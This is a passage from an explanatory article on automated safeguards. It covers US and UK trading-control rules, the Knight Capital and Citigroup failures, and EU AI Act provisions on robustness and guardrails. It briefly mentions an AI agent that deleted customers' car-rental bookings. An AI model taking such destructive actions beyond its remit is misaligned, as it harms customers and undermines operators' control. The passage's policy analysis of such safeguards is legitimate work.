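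ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) discusses using a conventional safety function to guard AI-controlled equipment, as in Simplex. It also covers using AI inside a safety function and using AI to design one. The certification company Nemko notes in *ISO/IEC TR 5469* that the technical report offers guidance but no requirements.

Its successor, TS 22440, is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

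## Legally required limits on trading algorithms

Companies and research teams chose to build most of the gates described so far, but in share trading the law requires them. A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one, and the firm usually has to honour the trades even if the orders were mistaken. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange.

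### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The rule covers any broker that can trade directly on an exchange, whether it sends its own orders or lets customers send theirs under its name. Under the rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), the broker needs controls "reasonably designed" to:

- reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
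- reject an order with an inappropriate price or size, judged alone or together with others over a short period
- reject orders that look like duplicates
- stop orders that would break other securities rules, such as an order for a stock the customer may not trade
- restrict the trading system to people and accounts the broker has approved.

The rule gives no figures and lets each broker set its own "appropriate" limits. This is sensible because an order that is routine for a pension fund may be an obvious error for a small investor, but it also lets a broker set a limit so high that it rarely stops anything. The rule requires only that controls be "reasonably designed", which is weaker than requiring an invariant because a well-built control may let a bad order through without the broker having broken the rule.

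The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control". A customer who wants to make a large trade has a reason to loosen them. The broker may assign some of the other checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better, but the original broker remains responsible for them. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff limited this exception to customers that are not trading for their own account, and confirmed that brokers may use risk tools from independent suppliers.

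At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, treats periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in one of its programs lost the firm over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The account below comes from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

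The program, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent it to exchanges as a series of smaller "child" orders. An old function called Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS, so Power Peg no longer stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

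In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and no second person checked the work. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. In response to 212 parent orders, it sent millions of child orders, which led to about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

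The condition that failed has the same form as the shop's refund rule. Let q be the number of shares in the parent order, f the number already traded and w the number in child orders still waiting. SMARS should send a new child order for a shares only if

f + w + a ≤ q.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS, and nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight did have other limits:

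| Limit or control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks for mistaken orders in the systems that fed SMARS | The parent orders were correct, and the fault came later |
| Cap on an order's price, 9.5% from the best market price | It did not apply to orders received before the market opened, as these were |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades | No automatic control used it |
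| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders still waiting to trade |
| PMON, a screen that showed positions | It showed trades only after they had happened and could not block any |

If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit in less than a second, so a program that enforced the limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

Knight had also done the reviews that the rule requires. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading, and Knight changed that desk's system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In his certificate, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight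 paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm was subject to British rules, which also require controls against mistaken orders. On 2 May 2022, one of its traders meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the program created orders for 349 stocks worth a total of $444 billion.

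The trader then checked a field that should have shown this total. The program could not get the price it needed and used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, about what someone selling $58 million would expect. Other fields had the correct total, but the trader did not check them. An empty field or an error message would have been safer than a default that produced a plausible number.

The order system had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancels an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block only displays a warning, which escalates the decision to the trader who has just made the mistake and who can dismiss the warning.

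The basket produced 711 messages in one pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. Of the messages, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. One soft block was for baskets worth more than $100 million, but its message stated that the total could not be found for lack of market data. A final confirmation window did show the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

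The FCA traced what happened to the 349 orders:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By then, 14 minutes after the order, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4%. The two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

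The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares, so 349 orders of just under $2 billion each could have passed, for a total of almost $700 billion. The bank's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup added that block there 11 days after the incident and cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million.

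The gate cancelled 58 orders and passed the other 291, leaving a basket that nobody had asked for. When 58 parts of a request break a limit, the rest is probably wrong too, so holding the whole request would make more sense.

Passing only part of a request can cause harm even when the request is correct. In 2018, a client of the same firm wanted to move 3.5 million shares by selling and buying them at the same moment. Like the airline customer left without a ticket, the client needed both steps to happen or neither. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it and resubmitted 2 million shares, but did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that the unmatched purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million.

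### Totals, alerts and automatic shutdown

A limit on a total has to count the right things. If a firm adds up purchases and subtracts sales, Knight's position was only $0.35 billion. Let xᵢ be the value of the firm's position in stock i, negative if it owes shares, and let C be the limit. The useful condition is

Σ |xᵢ| ≤ C,

which ignores the signs and gives $6.65 billion for Knight. The total must also include orders that have not yet traded, just as the assistant's transfer cap counts each amount before the program pays it. A good gate will still pass an order that reduces a position, because otherwise a firm over its limit could not get back under it.

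Both firms received many warnings. On the day of its failure, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", starting at about 8 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally did not read them. People watching PMON saw a large position building up, but the screen didn't display the limits, and it ran late when trading was heavy.

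At Citigroup, the team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the traders covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. They were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket and followed up four hours later.

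More alerts would probably not have helped either firm. At Knight's rate, about 90,000 trades would have gone through in the minute a person might take to respond. It is safer if the program stops by itself and a person decides whether it may continue. Citigroup's trading system did this when it suspended 242 orders that only staff could release. Its algorithm also spread sales over the day, so less than 1% of the $189 billion it accepted had traded before the trader noticed the error. This gave the trader time to act, much as Railway's 48-hour delay does for deleted data.

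Knight could automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded a loss limit, but it had no such control and no written procedure for halting SMARS. Its technicians looked for the fault while orders kept going out. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers as well. A shutdown would have stopped new trades but not undone earlier ones, so the limit that triggers it has to be low.

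Rule 15c3-5 makes the broker responsible for the limits, but a firm can still neglect them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock whose price moved too far after an order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 incident, in which the control suspended only eight orders. A temporary change should have an end date, after which the old limit returns unless someone renews the change. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. Doing so could have revealed that nothing limited the whole basket.

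### What EU law requires of AI systems

The EU's AI Act has its strictest continuing duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, or as safety components in products like medical devices. A shop's refund assistant would probably not count. Under the robustness duty in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

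Article 15 uses the word "may", so it does not require redundancy or a fail-safe plan. Redundancy alone is also weak protection against design faults, since an identical backup has the same fault, as happened on Ariane 5. The article does require resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. This could well cover prompt injection. But the article does not mention checks on a model's output or tool calls, and unlike the functional-safety standards, it sets no maximum failure rate for a safeguard.

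These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

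The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Developers were waiting for those standards to turn phrases like "as resilient as possible" into testable requirements.

The same law comes closer to specifying checks at a model's interface. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that create sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against them.

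Recital 12 lists safeguards that a provider could use, including output controls, "runtime prompt guardrails", content classification and filtering. It also lists measures that do not run at the interface, such as cleaning the training data. Because a recital explains a law and does not create duties, a provider could comply without any particular check if its other measures worked well enough. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

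### Whether the law should name the checks

When an AI agent trades shares through a US broker, its orders must already pass specific checks, because Rule 15c3-5 applies no matter what produced an order. The question is whether lawmakers should write similar rules for agents that move money, delete records or answer questions in other settings.

One argument for requiring such limits by law is that companies leave out checks that are easy to add, even when they have good reason to include them. Knight had not connected a $2 million limit to its router, although it stood to bear any loss itself, and its loss was far larger than the fine. A company has less reason to be careful when the harm falls mainly on others, such as the car rental customers whose bookings PocketOS's agent deleted. A specific check is also easier for a regulator to inspect than general resilience. An official can ask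 whether a hard limit on the total exists and see a test of it before anything goes wrong.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who negotiated the image ban, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers had targeted the technology because "we cannot enforce human behaviour here". He expected platforms to refuse certain prompts, as chatbots already do. He also said that legislation moves much more slowly than innovation, and argued for regulating by risk. The slow pace of legislation is a reason not to write particular techniques into law. If the EU had required a separate classifier for a model's output in 2025, Anthropic might have had trouble replacing its output classifier with the cheaper and apparently stronger design it published a year later.

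Developers of open models also object that they publish files other people run on their own computers, so they cannot force anyone to keep a gate in place. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the law was final, argued that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system. The final text partly meets this concern. Under Recital 12, measures should be reasonable for the specific system, including how its provider distributes it. The recital also addresses circumvention that needs no significant technical modification.

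Limits on text are also harder to write than limits on trades. A program can compare an order's price with the market price exactly, but deciding whether text is harmful takes judgment, and a law cannot prevent mistakes in judgment. A law that capped only the share of harmful text that a system misses would push developers to block more harmless requests.

Firms may still follow a rule poorly. Knight's controls failed a year after Rule 15c3-5 began to apply, and Citigroup's failed after years of warnings from its supervisor. These two cases cannot show whether the rules work, because orders that a limit stops rarely become news.

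Rule 15c3-5 seems a better model for an agent's actions than for a chatbot's words. A similar law could require any company whose agent spends customers' money to set a limit on total spending, enforce it outside the model, stop the agent at the limit and test these controls every year. The company would choose the amount. For harmful text, the law could require developers to measure and report to a regulator how often their judges miss violations and how often they block harmless requests.
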